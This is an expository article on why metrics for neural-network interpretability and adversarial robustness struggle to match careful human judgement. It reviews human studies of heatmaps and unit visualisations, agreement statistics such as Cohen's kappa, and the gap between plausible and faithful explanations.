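# Measuring interpretability and robustness by human judgement: why good metrics are hard to develop

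## What would it mean for a metric to match human judgement?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical settings adjusted during training, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Two fields study how far people can rely on such programs. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a network and explain it in terms people can follow. Robustness researchers try to keep a network's answers steady when someone changes the input in a way that should not matter, such as by adding a faint speckle to a photograph.

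Measuring progress in interpretability requires knowing whether a person can follow a system or an explanation, and measuring progress in robustness requires knowing whether a change to the input ought to matter. Both depend on human judgement, which is slow and expensive to collect, so researchers tend to measure a proxy that is easier to obtain. They would like a human-aligned metric, meaning a score that ranks systems or explanations as careful human judgement would.

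### Units, features and explanations

A network passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A unit is a single neuron or channel in a layer. The natural way to start is to find out what each unit responds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal case: a unit in a language model whose value is high at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. When a researcher turns this unit up or down, the output moves towards or away from blue things. "This unit stands for blue" would then be an explanation of the unit that anybody could check.

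Many units respond strongly to several concepts that have no connection a person can see. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neuroscientists have found the same thing in biological brains. So researchers turned from units to features. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity that they think stands for one concept. A direction is a fixed pattern across many units, such as one unit going up, another going up half as much, and a third going down.

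To find features, researchers often train a separate small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Let $h$ be the list of numbers that describes the activity at one place in the main network. The SAE's encoder turns $h$ into a longer list $z$, often several times as long, and its decoder $D$ turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$. Training makes the following quantity small, on average, over a large body of text:

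$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of all the entries in $z$, so every active entry increases the loss, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much. The solution with the lowest loss leaves nearly all of $z$ at zero and rebuilds $h$ from the few entries that remain. Each entry has its own direction in the decoder, and these directions are the SAE's dictionary of features.

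That formula does not include human judgement. Researchers hope that people will find activity easier to read when only a few parts are active at a time, so they use sparsity as a proxy for being understandable. The proxy is imperfect even for engineering purposes, since Barez and colleagues note that gains in sparsity and reconstruction do not reliably lead to better performance in later use.

Someone must also say what each feature stands for. An analyst, or now often another language model, collects the inputs that activate the feature most strongly and writes a sentence about what they have in common. There may be no good sentence to write. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable piece of information, and they allow that a network may use concepts for which people have no word. An explanation can also be implausible, meaning that people do not find it convincing,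 or unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes what the model does. Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful are the more dangerous kind, because people who are convinced by them have no reason to look further.

### What counts as understanding

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a system interpretable if someone can explain or present it "in understandable terms to a human". They do not think every system needs to be interpretable. A machine that sorts letters by postal code does not, because engineers have tested it thoroughly and know what a good result is. Interpretability is needed when nobody can state the goal completely, as with a complex system whose possible failures no one can list in advance, or a loan model that should be fair in a sense nobody has been able to code.

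Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making differently, as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it better. The 2017 definition requires a person who understands, while this one requires a correct prediction, and it is not obvious that a person has to make it. An automated interpretability score, which a model produces by using an explanation to predict when a unit or feature is active, therefore comes close to measuring understanding directly in the later sense but is only a proxy for it in the 2017 sense.

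Doshi-Velez and Kim also sorted the ways of testing interpretability by how closely they resemble people's actual use of explanations. In application-grounded evaluation, experts do their real work with the explanations. If the explanations are supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use them to diagnose patients, and the researchers check whether the diagnoses improve. Doshi-Velez and Kim say the proper baseline is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped.

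Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. In a forward simulation test, a participant sees an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In a two-alternative forced choice test, the participant picks the better of two explanations and would be right half the time by guessing. Such tests cost less and allow larger samples, but they don't show whether an explanation that helps in the simple task would also help in real use, such as on a hospital ward.

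Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A researcher takes a type of model considered interpretable, such as a decision tree (a flowchart of questions about the input), and shows that a new method gives a more accurate tree, or an equally accurate one with fewer branches. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once someone has shown, for example in experiments with people, that the type of model or the quantity being measured tracks understanding. They also allow it when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

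Most papers on explainable AI probably don't test explainability with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. Only 253 had wording in the title or abstract that suggested tests with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a human study. That figure is almost certainly too low, because the search looked for particular phrases, such as "user evaluation", and would have missed papers that mention participants only in the main text. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share to just 7%. But they also cite an earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, which put the share at one in five. The two samples differ too much to compare directly, and the true share for serious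 work may well be closer to the higher number.

Some of the studies that did involve people were weak tests. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report the number of participants. Suh and colleagues report that many asked little more than whether participants found the method explainable, yes or no, or compared the new method with an obviously bad alternative. The yes-or-no question measures plausibility and cannot show that participants understood anything.

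### The changes that a person would ignore

In robustness research the person enters through the label. Take a program that classifies images, and write $f(x)$ for the label it gives to image $x$. Write $O(x)$ for the label that people give to the same image. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call $O$ the labelling oracle, and let it return a special "garbage" label for images that people cannot classify. The changes $\delta$ that ought not to matter are then those that leave the human label alone:

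$$S(x) = \{\delta : O(x + \delta) = O(x)\}$$

A classifier is robust at $x$ if $f(x+\delta) = O(x)$ for every $\delta$ in $S(x)$. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. Here, it is an altered image $x + \delta$ for which people give the same answer as before but the classifier gives a different one. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) includes the same requirement in its formal definition, so a change that alters the true label does not count as adversarial, whatever the classifier does.

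Nobody can compute $S(x)$. Each small photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. The number of possible images of that size has more than 7,000 digits, and people can label only a few thousand of them. The oracle is also something of an idealisation, since people disagree. For one experiment, Tramèr and colleagues asked a group of people to label each altered digit, and counted the label as changed only if more than 70% of the group agreed on the same new one.

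A distance metric that matched human judgement exactly would always place images with the same human label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that this metric is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. With such a metric, we could store one labelled image from each class and give any new image the label of the nearest stored image. By assumption, this label would always be correct, so the metric would solve the whole classification task and make the classifier under test unnecessary.

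A second human-defined set, which the literature does not always distinguish from the first, contains the changes that people cannot see. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) describes it with a "true perceptual distance" $d^*$, which is how different two images look to people, and a threshold below which they look the same. A visible sticker on a stop sign falls outside this set but belongs to $S(x)$, because the sign is still a stop sign. The right set depends on the attacker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and wants to get past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers will put up with cropping and other obvious changes as long as they can still enjoy the fight, so the changes don't need to be invisible.

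The set of invisible changes is no easier to compute. Laidlaw and colleagues call it "intractable to compute without a human in the loop", so researchers substitute a formula. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses the most popular alternative, a limit on the L-infinity norm (the largest change to any pixel), because what is "visually indistinguishable" depends on human perception, which is hard to define rigorously. For CIFAR-10, the usual limit is 8/255 of the full brightness range.

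The substitution affects what a score means. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people images that an attack had altered within that limit, and estimated that about 10% no longer fitted their original label. The human study was small, so the percentage is rough. But if it is close to right, a classifier that agreed with people on every image would score about 90% on the benchmark, and one that scored 100% would disagree with people on about 10% of the images.

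Researchers can also rely too heavily on the human label. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) argues that if an adversarial example were defined as a departure from human judgement, nobody could ever make one for humans. Yet people do misread altered images, at least when they have little time to look. The paper therefore treats the label that people gave to the clean image as correct, and assumes that a small alteration has not changed the true class. The definition of a human-aligned metric specifies careful judgement for this reason, since a metric that matched people's hurried judgements would reproduce their mistakes.

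### Validity, reliability and correlation

To tell whether a proxy matches human judgements, one can apply the social sciences' two old requirements for any measurement, validity and reliability. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2023) describes validity as "measuring what you want to measure" and reliability as consistency. The review observes that the two often conflict. Human ratings tend to be more valid because they are closer to the experience that matters, but they vary from one rater to the next. A formula returns the same number every time. For example, the largest change to any pixel is a perfectly reliable measurement, but its reliability does not show whether it is a valid measurement of what people see.

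Reliability and validity can improve together, though slowly. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses the thermometer as an example. Early thermometers disagreed with one another, which led their makers to look for a more dependable liquid, and calibrating the instruments led to a better idea of what temperature is. The paper also asks for external validity, meaning that a result should hold outside test conditions.

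The usual evidence that a metric matches human judgement is a correlation. If $m_i$ is the metric's score for item $i$ and $h_i$ is the average human rating, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)(h_i - \bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2 \, \sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2}}$$

where the bars denote averages. It runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (the scores rise together in a perfectly straight line). Many researchers use a version that replaces scores with ranks, since they care mainly about which system comes out ahead.

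A metric's correlation with human judgement depends on which items were rated and who rated them. According to *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), researchers first validated most metrics for machine-written text against human judgements on one specific task, and later studies on other data often found inconsistent correlations or none. Even a metric that correlates well with ratings of a particular quality can be ineffective at measuring it, according to work by Ernst and colleagues cited in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024). This could happen if better systems write summaries that are both more fluent and more accurate. A score that registers only fluency would then correlate with ratings of accuracy, even though it would also rate a fluent summary full of errors highly.

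A metric may correlate poorly with human ratings because the ratings are noisy. Suppose two separate groups of people rate the same explanations, and their average ratings correlate at 0.64. If the groups' errors are independent and of similar size, even a metric that captured the true quality perfectly would correlate with either group's averages at only about $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.80$. This is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation a metric could reach given the random error in the human data. A metric that reaches 0.76 is close to this ceiling, but it would have real room for improvement if the ceiling were 0.95. Readers can't tell which case applies when a paper reports the correlation without the ceiling.

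### Agreement beyond chance

The human judgement is often a label (harmful or harmless, active or inactive) rather than a rating. Suppose people have labelled 100 chatbot answers, 10 as harmful and 90 as harmless, and a judge (a model that labels outputs in place of a person) labels the same answers. Precision is the share of the answers the judge flags as harmful that people also labelled harmful. Recall is the share of the answers people labelled harmful that the judge also flags.

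Now take a judge that always answers "harmless". It agrees with people on 90 of the 100 answers, which looks respectable. Its recall is zero, and its precision has no value, because it never flags anything. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that exposes this judge. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by AI coding agents, gives the standard formula:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

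Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. The judge says "harmless" 100% of the time and people say it 90% of the time, so by chance they would agree on "harmless" in $1.0 \times 0.9 = 0.9$ of cases and on "harmful" in $0 \times 0.1 = 0$, which gives $P_e = 0.9$. $P_o$ is also 0.9, so kappa is zero. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses a common convention that counts 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial and anything above that as almost perfect.

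A second judge flags 8 of the 10 harmful answers and mistakenly flags 4 of the 90 harmless ones. Suppose it then judges a larger set in which only 1% of answers are harmful, and its error rates on harmful and harmless answers stay the same.

| Judge and set | Agreement | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "harmless"; 10% harmful | 90% | none | 0% | 0 |
| Working judge; 10% harmful | 94% | 67% | 80% | 0.69 |
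| Working judge; 1% harmful | 95% | 15% | 80% | 0.25 |

Kappa clearly separates the useless judge from the working one, while raw agreement barely does. But kappa falls from "substantial" to well below "moderate" when harm becomes rarer and nothing else changes. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox, and it matters a lot for safety work, where bad cases are usually rare.

Researchers differ on how to report agreement when one label dominates. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three AI judges with a human consensus on chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis. It used kappa because it expected one label to dominate, and found values of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside kappa for the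 same reason. Both choices make sense, because a judge that always gives the common answer scores poorly on kappa, but kappas from sets with different rates of harm are not comparable.

The paradox can also be used to excuse real disagreement. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, one judge, Gemini-3-Flash, reached a kappa of 0.85 with people on one type of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two types that rarely occurred. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* attributes the low values to rarity. Rarity explains why they are so close to zero, but not why they are negative, since kappa is negative only when the judge and the people agree less often than expected by chance. When nearly every case is clearly not a violation, this can hardly happen unless the two flagged almost none of the same violations.

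*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues against using kappa to choose a judge, because kappa measures whether two raters are consistent with each other, and correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. The paper instead proposes balanced accuracy, which is the average of the judge's success rates on harmful and harmless answers. The judge that always answers "harmless" gets 50%, and the working judge gets 88% in both sets. The score is stable, but it doesn't show that 44 of the working judge's 52 flags in the second set are false alarms.

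The argument also assumes that the human labels are correct. This is reasonable for the robustness of an image classifier, because what people see in the picture defines the right answer. Careful people disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, so the assumption is weaker there. It fails for explanations of a network, because the person who finds an explanation convincing usually has no independent knowledge of what the network does.

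## What do people's judgements reveal about an explanation?

People can usually tell whether an explanation of a neural network makes sense to them, but not whether it is true. Researchers can ask participants whether an explanation seems good, or give them a task and measure whether the explanation helps them do it.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked 32 students, who had each taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, to predict the outputs of two networks. One network labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The same students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why a network gave its answer. If people can recognise a helpful explanation, higher ratings should go with more correct predictions.

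Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predict a model's output more accurately when they rate its explanations more highly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. For personal records, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. A real link is still possible, since 5 points per step would add up to roughly 30 points across the whole scale. The study therefore doesn't prove that ratings are worthless, but anyone who relies on them is assuming a link that Hase and Bansal did not find.

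A test of performance needs a comparison with people who get no explanation. Barez and colleagues define the utility of an explanation as the difference:

$$\text{utility} = P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

If we replace "correct prediction" with "error fixed", we get a measure called debugging utility. Another measure, consistency, is the Cohen's kappa between two people's readings of the same explanation. Consistency is worth checking, but two people can agree on a wrong reading.

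### Matching images to a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced a performance test for single units. It used GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's more than one million labelled photographs.

To prepare a trial, the researchers choose a unit, run a large set of photographs through the network and rank them by how strongly they activate the unit. They take nine reference images and one query image from each end of the ranking. The participant sees the strongly activating references on one side of the screen, the weakly activating ones on the other, and the two query images in the middle. The participant must pick the query image that also activates the unit strongly, answers by clicking a confidence level from 1 to 3, and then learns whether the choice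 was right. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Borowski and colleagues wanted to evaluate feature visualisation, a popular way of making a synthetic picture of what a unit responds to. The method starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation, with extra rules that keep the result from looking like static. Some trials used these synthetic pictures as the references, and others used the photographs, which were meant only as a simple baseline. The ten participants did better with the photographs, choosing correctly in 92% of trials, compared with 82% for the synthetic pictures, and answering nearly four seconds faster. Without any references they were close to chance, so the synthetic pictures helped, but less than a few photographs that take almost no effort to find.

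A second experiment, with 23 participants, found no significant difference between experts and lay people. How the researchers presented the reference images mattered more. Accuracy for photographs was 91% with the full set of eighteen references and 73% with a single strongly activating one. For synthetic pictures, it was 72% and 64%. A score from this test therefore depends on how the references are presented as well as on the unit being tested.

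Participants performed well above chance with synthetic pictures, but they disagreed widely about how intuitive such pictures were, and the average rating was neutral. A few said the pictures were exhausting to understand. Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when participants found the right image, and that they don't know how participants did it. The test doesn't require participants to name what the unit responds to. That is an advantage when no word exists for the concept, but it also means that a participant can succeed by matching colours or textures, and a high score does not guarantee that anyone could write an accurate label for the unit.

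Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used crowd workers to run the test on nine image classifiers. They had some reason to expect larger networks and those trained on more data to be easier to interpret, because a network with more units can pack fewer concepts into each one, and networks trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and the training sets from 1 million to 400 million images. They chose 767 units at random and collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people, of which about 76,000 passed all the checks for attention and other problems.

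With photographs as references, participants scored about 80% for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most modern designs were slightly harder. The networks' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%, but it did not predict how well participants could interpret their units with photographs. Photographs helped participants more than synthetic pictures did for every network tested with both. Synthetic pictures helped more for a network trained to resist adversarial examples than for its normally trained counterpart, which is one hint of a link between robustness and interpretability.

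The study was large enough to detect differences of about 10 percentage points between networks, the size Zimmermann and colleagues considered important in practice, so it could have missed smaller ones. Its largest network is also tiny compared with current language models, and it tested single units, whereas many researchers now study the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The result is good evidence that making image classifiers bigger does not automatically make their units more readable, but much weaker evidence about scale in general.

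A more troubling result from the same study is that accuracy dropped sharply when the query images were less extreme. The main test took its query images from the extreme ends of the list. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated it for two networks with images from the 99th percentile, which still activate the unit more strongly than 99% of images do. With synthetic references, accuracy fell almost to chance. The units that people interpreted best in the main test did not reliably remain interpretable in the harder one.

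The harder test might be unfair if a unit responds to one thing at the very top of its range and to another just below. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this and found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. This makes the objection less likely, although a mixture of responses can still produce a smooth curve. If a unit does respond to different things at different strengths, a good explanation should convey that too. People who score 80% in the easy version have learned what the images that activate the unit most strongly look like, which is much less than learning what the unit does.

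The scores of single units are also noisy, because each unit received only 30 valid responses. If participants' true accuracy for a unit is 80%, sampling alone gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 30}$, or about 7 percentage points. The scores of two equally readable units would then differ by 10 points or more about a third of the time. More responses would help, but Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing every unit in GoogLeNet would cost around $25,000. They published their data so that others could build automated substitutes, such as the Machine Interpretability Score.

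They also tried two simple substitutes. One measured whether a unit's activation was concentrated in one part of the image, and the other measured its sparsity, meaning how rarely the unit was active. Neither had a meaningful relation to people's accuracy. The sparsity result matters because SAE training relies on a similar proxy. The proxy may still work for SAE features, since they are not single units, but that needs separate evidence.

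### Predicting a model's answers

A person may understand many units and still not know how the whole network will classify a picture. Explanations of whole decisions are usually heatmaps, also called saliency maps or attribution maps, which colour each pixel by its importance to the network's answer.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured whether heatmaps teach people to predict a classifier's answers. In each of three rounds, 1,150 crowd workers studied five images along with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without heatmaps. Colin and colleagues withheld the heatmaps during testing because a heatmap can give the answer away. If a method only encoded the classifier's answer in its colours, participants who could see the heatmap would predict perfectly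 but learn nothing about how the classifier works.

Heatmaps helped people predict a classifier's answers in some tasks but not others. In the first task, the classifier told huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow or grass. By the third round, participants correctly predicted 63% of its answers if they had studied without heatmaps and 84% if they had studied with Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method. The second task used two families of leaves that lay people cannot tell apart by shape, and three of the six heatmap methods gave a significant but smaller benefit. The third task used kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused, and no method helped.

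The best method also differed between tasks. The simplest one, which colours each pixel by how much a small change in it would alter the output, was among the worst for huskies and among the best for leaves. So it may only make sense to call a heatmap method useful for a particular task.

Colin and colleagues report utility as a ratio of accuracies, whereas Barez and colleagues report the difference. Grad-CAM's overall score for huskies was 1.34, so its users were about a third more accurate than people without heatmaps. The choice of formula can reverse a ranking when the baselines differ. For example, an improvement from 50% to 60% is larger than one from 80% to 92% as a ratio, but smaller as a difference.

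To find out why heatmaps failed for the foxes, Colin and colleagues first measured the heatmaps' faithfulness with a standard automated metric. The metric deletes the pixels a heatmap marks as most important and records how far the classifier's score falls. A steep fall is taken as a sign that the heatmap is faithful. Heatmaps that did better on this metric were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less useful. The complexity of the heatmaps did not explain the failure either.

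The results better fitted a third explanation, that heatmaps do not help when the highlighted regions of the two classes look alike. A heatmap can show that the classifier used the ears, but not whether it responded to pointed ears or wide ones. This account is sensible, and the correlation behind it was strong. But there were only three tasks, and all the failures came from the foxes, so another difference between that task and the other two could have produced the same pattern.

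The results for text and tables are no better. Hase and Bansal's students first studied 16 examples with the network's answers and predicted its answers to new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted again. In a separate test, called counterfactual simulation, they saw an input, the network's answer and an altered version of the input, and predicted whether the answer would change. Half of the network's answers were right and half were wrong, so that students could not succeed by always guessing the true label.

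Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods, and two gave a clear improvement, in one comparison each. LIME, which approximates the network near one input with a simple weighted sum, raised accuracy on personal records by 11 points. A method that shows the most similar known case raised accuracy on counterfactual simulation by 10 points. Two significant results are not impressive, because the study made 20 comparisons, some of which reused the same responses, and at the usual threshold chance alone would produce one on average. The fifth method, which combined the other four, earned some of the highest ratings but brought no clear improvement.

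An explanation that names a word sufficient for the network's answer doesn't show how the network will answer without that word. For example, the network judged a review that began "A bittersweet film" to be positive, and one explanation attributed this to the word "bittersweet". The altered version called the film "teary" and changed some later words, and the network judged it negative. Only 7 of the students' 13 predictions for this item were right after they had seen explanations.

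Such discouraging results are common. Borowski and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments with people and found that reports of a benefit only slightly outnumbered inconclusive and negative ones.

### Deciding whether to trust a model

People who use an image classifier can see its answer, so they often care more about whether it is right than about predicting it. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay people a photograph with the classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images from the class the classifier had chosen.

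As a control, the study included heatmaps from a program that finds the most noticeable object in a photograph without using the classifier. The test images for the accuracies below are split equally between images that the classifier got right, images that it got wrong, and adversarial examples that it also got wrong. Stanford Dogs contains photographs of 120 breeds, many of which lay people cannot tell apart.

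| What participants saw besides the label | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

For ImageNet, similar images did best, and the heatmaps that took the classifier into account were not significantly better than the one that ignored it. For dogs, people did significantly worse with similar images or one kind of heatmap than with confidence alone, partly because explanations tended to make them accept the wrong labels of adversarial examples. Similar images helped on ordinary dog photographs in their natural proportions. In a small study, 11 machine learning researchers also did better with similar images than with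 Grad-CAM, scoring 77% and 68% respectively.

In Colin and colleagues' experiments, a heatmap that ignored the classifier gave no clear benefit in any of the three tasks, while real heatmaps did help with huskies and leaves. The results of the two studies differ because the tasks did. People need information about a classifier to predict that it relies on snow. To judge whether a label is right, they have to look carefully at the photograph, and any heatmap that draws attention to the main object may help a little. An explanation can therefore score well on a test of label judgement even if it contains no information about the model.

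Nguyen and colleagues also compared three automated heatmap scores with participants' accuracy. All three scores are based on the assumption that a good heatmap highlights the object, and are calculated by comparing the heatmap with a box that people drew around the object. The pointing game, for instance, counts a hit when the heatmap's strongest point falls inside the box. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations with participants' accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22. In all other cases, they were between −0.12 and 0.07.

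These low correlations have become a standard argument against such scores, but they were measured with too little human data to be strong evidence. Each method had about 30 participants, who each saw 30 of the 450 images, so each image's accuracy was estimated from roughly two answers. If true accuracy averages 80% and varies between images with a standard deviation of 20 points, the noise ceiling is about 0.63, and an observed correlation of 0.22 would correspond to a true one of about 0.35. That is still weak, and the near-zero results would stay near zero. The assumption behind the scores is also doubtful, because a faithful heatmap for the husky classifier should highlight the snow and would therefore fail the pointing game.

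### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers often treat a plausible explanation as if it were a faithful one. In its example, a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend would be better off with no explanation than with a convincing but false account of how the program reached that prediction.

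They conclude that researchers should not use human ratings to evaluate faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, people cannot supply correct explanations to compare the model's explanations against. Labels for the right answer do not help either, because an explanation must also account for the model's mistakes.

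Jacovi and Goldberg extend the warning to some performance tests. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights, reject the silly ones, and make better decisions, even though every explanation would be false. The classifier-blind heatmaps in Nguyen and colleagues' study are a milder real case. They were as useful as the others but described nothing about the classifier.

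The trick would not work nearly as well in Colin and colleagues' test. Random words seen during training could hint at which answers were mistakes, but participants have to predict the model's answers to new inputs without any highlights. To do well, they need a rule that also works on those inputs. This is about as close as a test with people comes to measuring faithfulness, but it is still indirect. A participant might work out a correct rule from the examples with the help of a poor explanation, or fail to find one because an accurate explanation is too complicated.

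Faithfulness can also be tested without people. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) checks whether a heatmap changes when random numbers replace the network's parameters. It should change, because everything a network has learned is in its parameters. For the simple function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, an explanation based on sensitivity is just the pair $(w_1, w_2)$, so different parameters give a different explanation. The check randomizes the whole network at once, layer by layer from the output backwards, or one layer at a time, and compares the heatmaps before and after.

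A second check retrains the network on data with shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of heatmap methods, reports that some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, do not depend on the network's parameters or training data. Their heatmaps had looked convincing for a reason unrelated to the network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) compares such maps to the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in any photograph and so produces a clear picture of the object whatever the classifier does.

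*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of this check depends on the images used. It used images containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed from those of a random network, so it passed. It probably failed earlier in part because many photographs contain a single main object, which a map may outline whether or not the network has been trained.

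Passing the randomisation check is necessary for a heatmap to be faithful to the model, but far from sufficient. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* takes the large changes in its own heatmaps under randomisation as a sign that they highlight what the model sees. But a map that turned the parameters into meaningless speckle would change just as much. Nguyen and colleagues note that Grad-CAM passes the check, yet it helped their participants no more than the classifier-blind heatmap did.

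Explanations of units can mislead in a similar way. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) fed a large set of sentences to BERT, an early language model, and read the ones that most strongly activated a chosen unit in its last layer. These sentences had an obvious theme, which a reader could naturally have taken for the unit's meaning. But when they used a different dataset, the sentences that most strongly activated the same unit had another theme, just as obvious.

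Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers a narrow range of possible English sentences. A direction in the network's activity can match a concept within one dataset, or within one small region of the network's activity, without representing that concept everywhere. They recommend that researchers use several datasets. Careful readers would have made the same mistake, and ten of them might well have agreed on the same wrong label, giving an excellent kappa. With their harder test, Zimmermann and colleagues found a similar problem inside a single dataset, where the pattern that people saw in the top images often did not hold for images ranked slightly lower.

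### Intuition as evidence

Borowski and colleagues cite Leavitt and Morcos's complaint that interpretability research relies on intuition and too rarely tests hypotheses that could turn out false. Researchers who approach the field as engineers have taken this criticism further. Suppose someone looks at the images that activate a unit and decides that it detects wheels. A paper that reports this as a finding has treated a hypothesis as a conclusion. To test it, researchers could switch the unit off and see whether the network gets worse at recognising cars but not cats.

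The critics also worry about how relying on intuition shapes the field over time. If researchers keep the methods whose results look sensible, they will select for methods that explain simple mechanisms, because people grasp those most easily, but the dangerous behaviour of an advanced system may not be simple. Intuition also invites cherry-picking. If a paper shows only its six best-looking units, readers learn how the method performs at its best, when they need to know how it performs on average or at its worst.

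The experiments support the first worry more than the second. When Borowski and colleagues compared units by difficulty, the easy ones seemed to respond to clear shapes or parts of objects, and some of the hard ones to features that match no human concept. A field that judged by what people can read would favour the easy units. To check for cherry-picking, they compared units that the developers of feature visualisation had picked as interpretable with units chosen at random, and found no significant difference in participants' accuracy. With so few participants, they could have missed a moderate difference, but the hand-picked pictures were at least not wildly unrepresentative.

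Most of this criticism applies to asking people what they think of an explanation. It applies much less to the forced-choice test or Colin and colleagues' prediction task, where the next image can prove a participant's idea about the network wrong. Some of the same critics run tests like these themselves, planting a hidden flaw in a network and counting how often participants can identify it with the help of an interpretability tool.

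A more basic reply is that understanding is something people have. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, calls interpretability "by definition" a matter of explaining the model to humans. It adds that people need explanations to be selective, so an explanation they can use will never reflect the model perfectly. If so, a method could pass every automated test of faithfulness without helping its users understand the model, and only an experiment with users would show this.

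The reply is right about explanations that a person will act on, such as those for a doctor or a safety auditor, but it does not apply to explanations that only another program will use. It also does not justify relying on ratings. If the aim is for people to understand, researchers have to find out whether they do, and the evidence gives no reason to think that people's own impressions are enough to show this.

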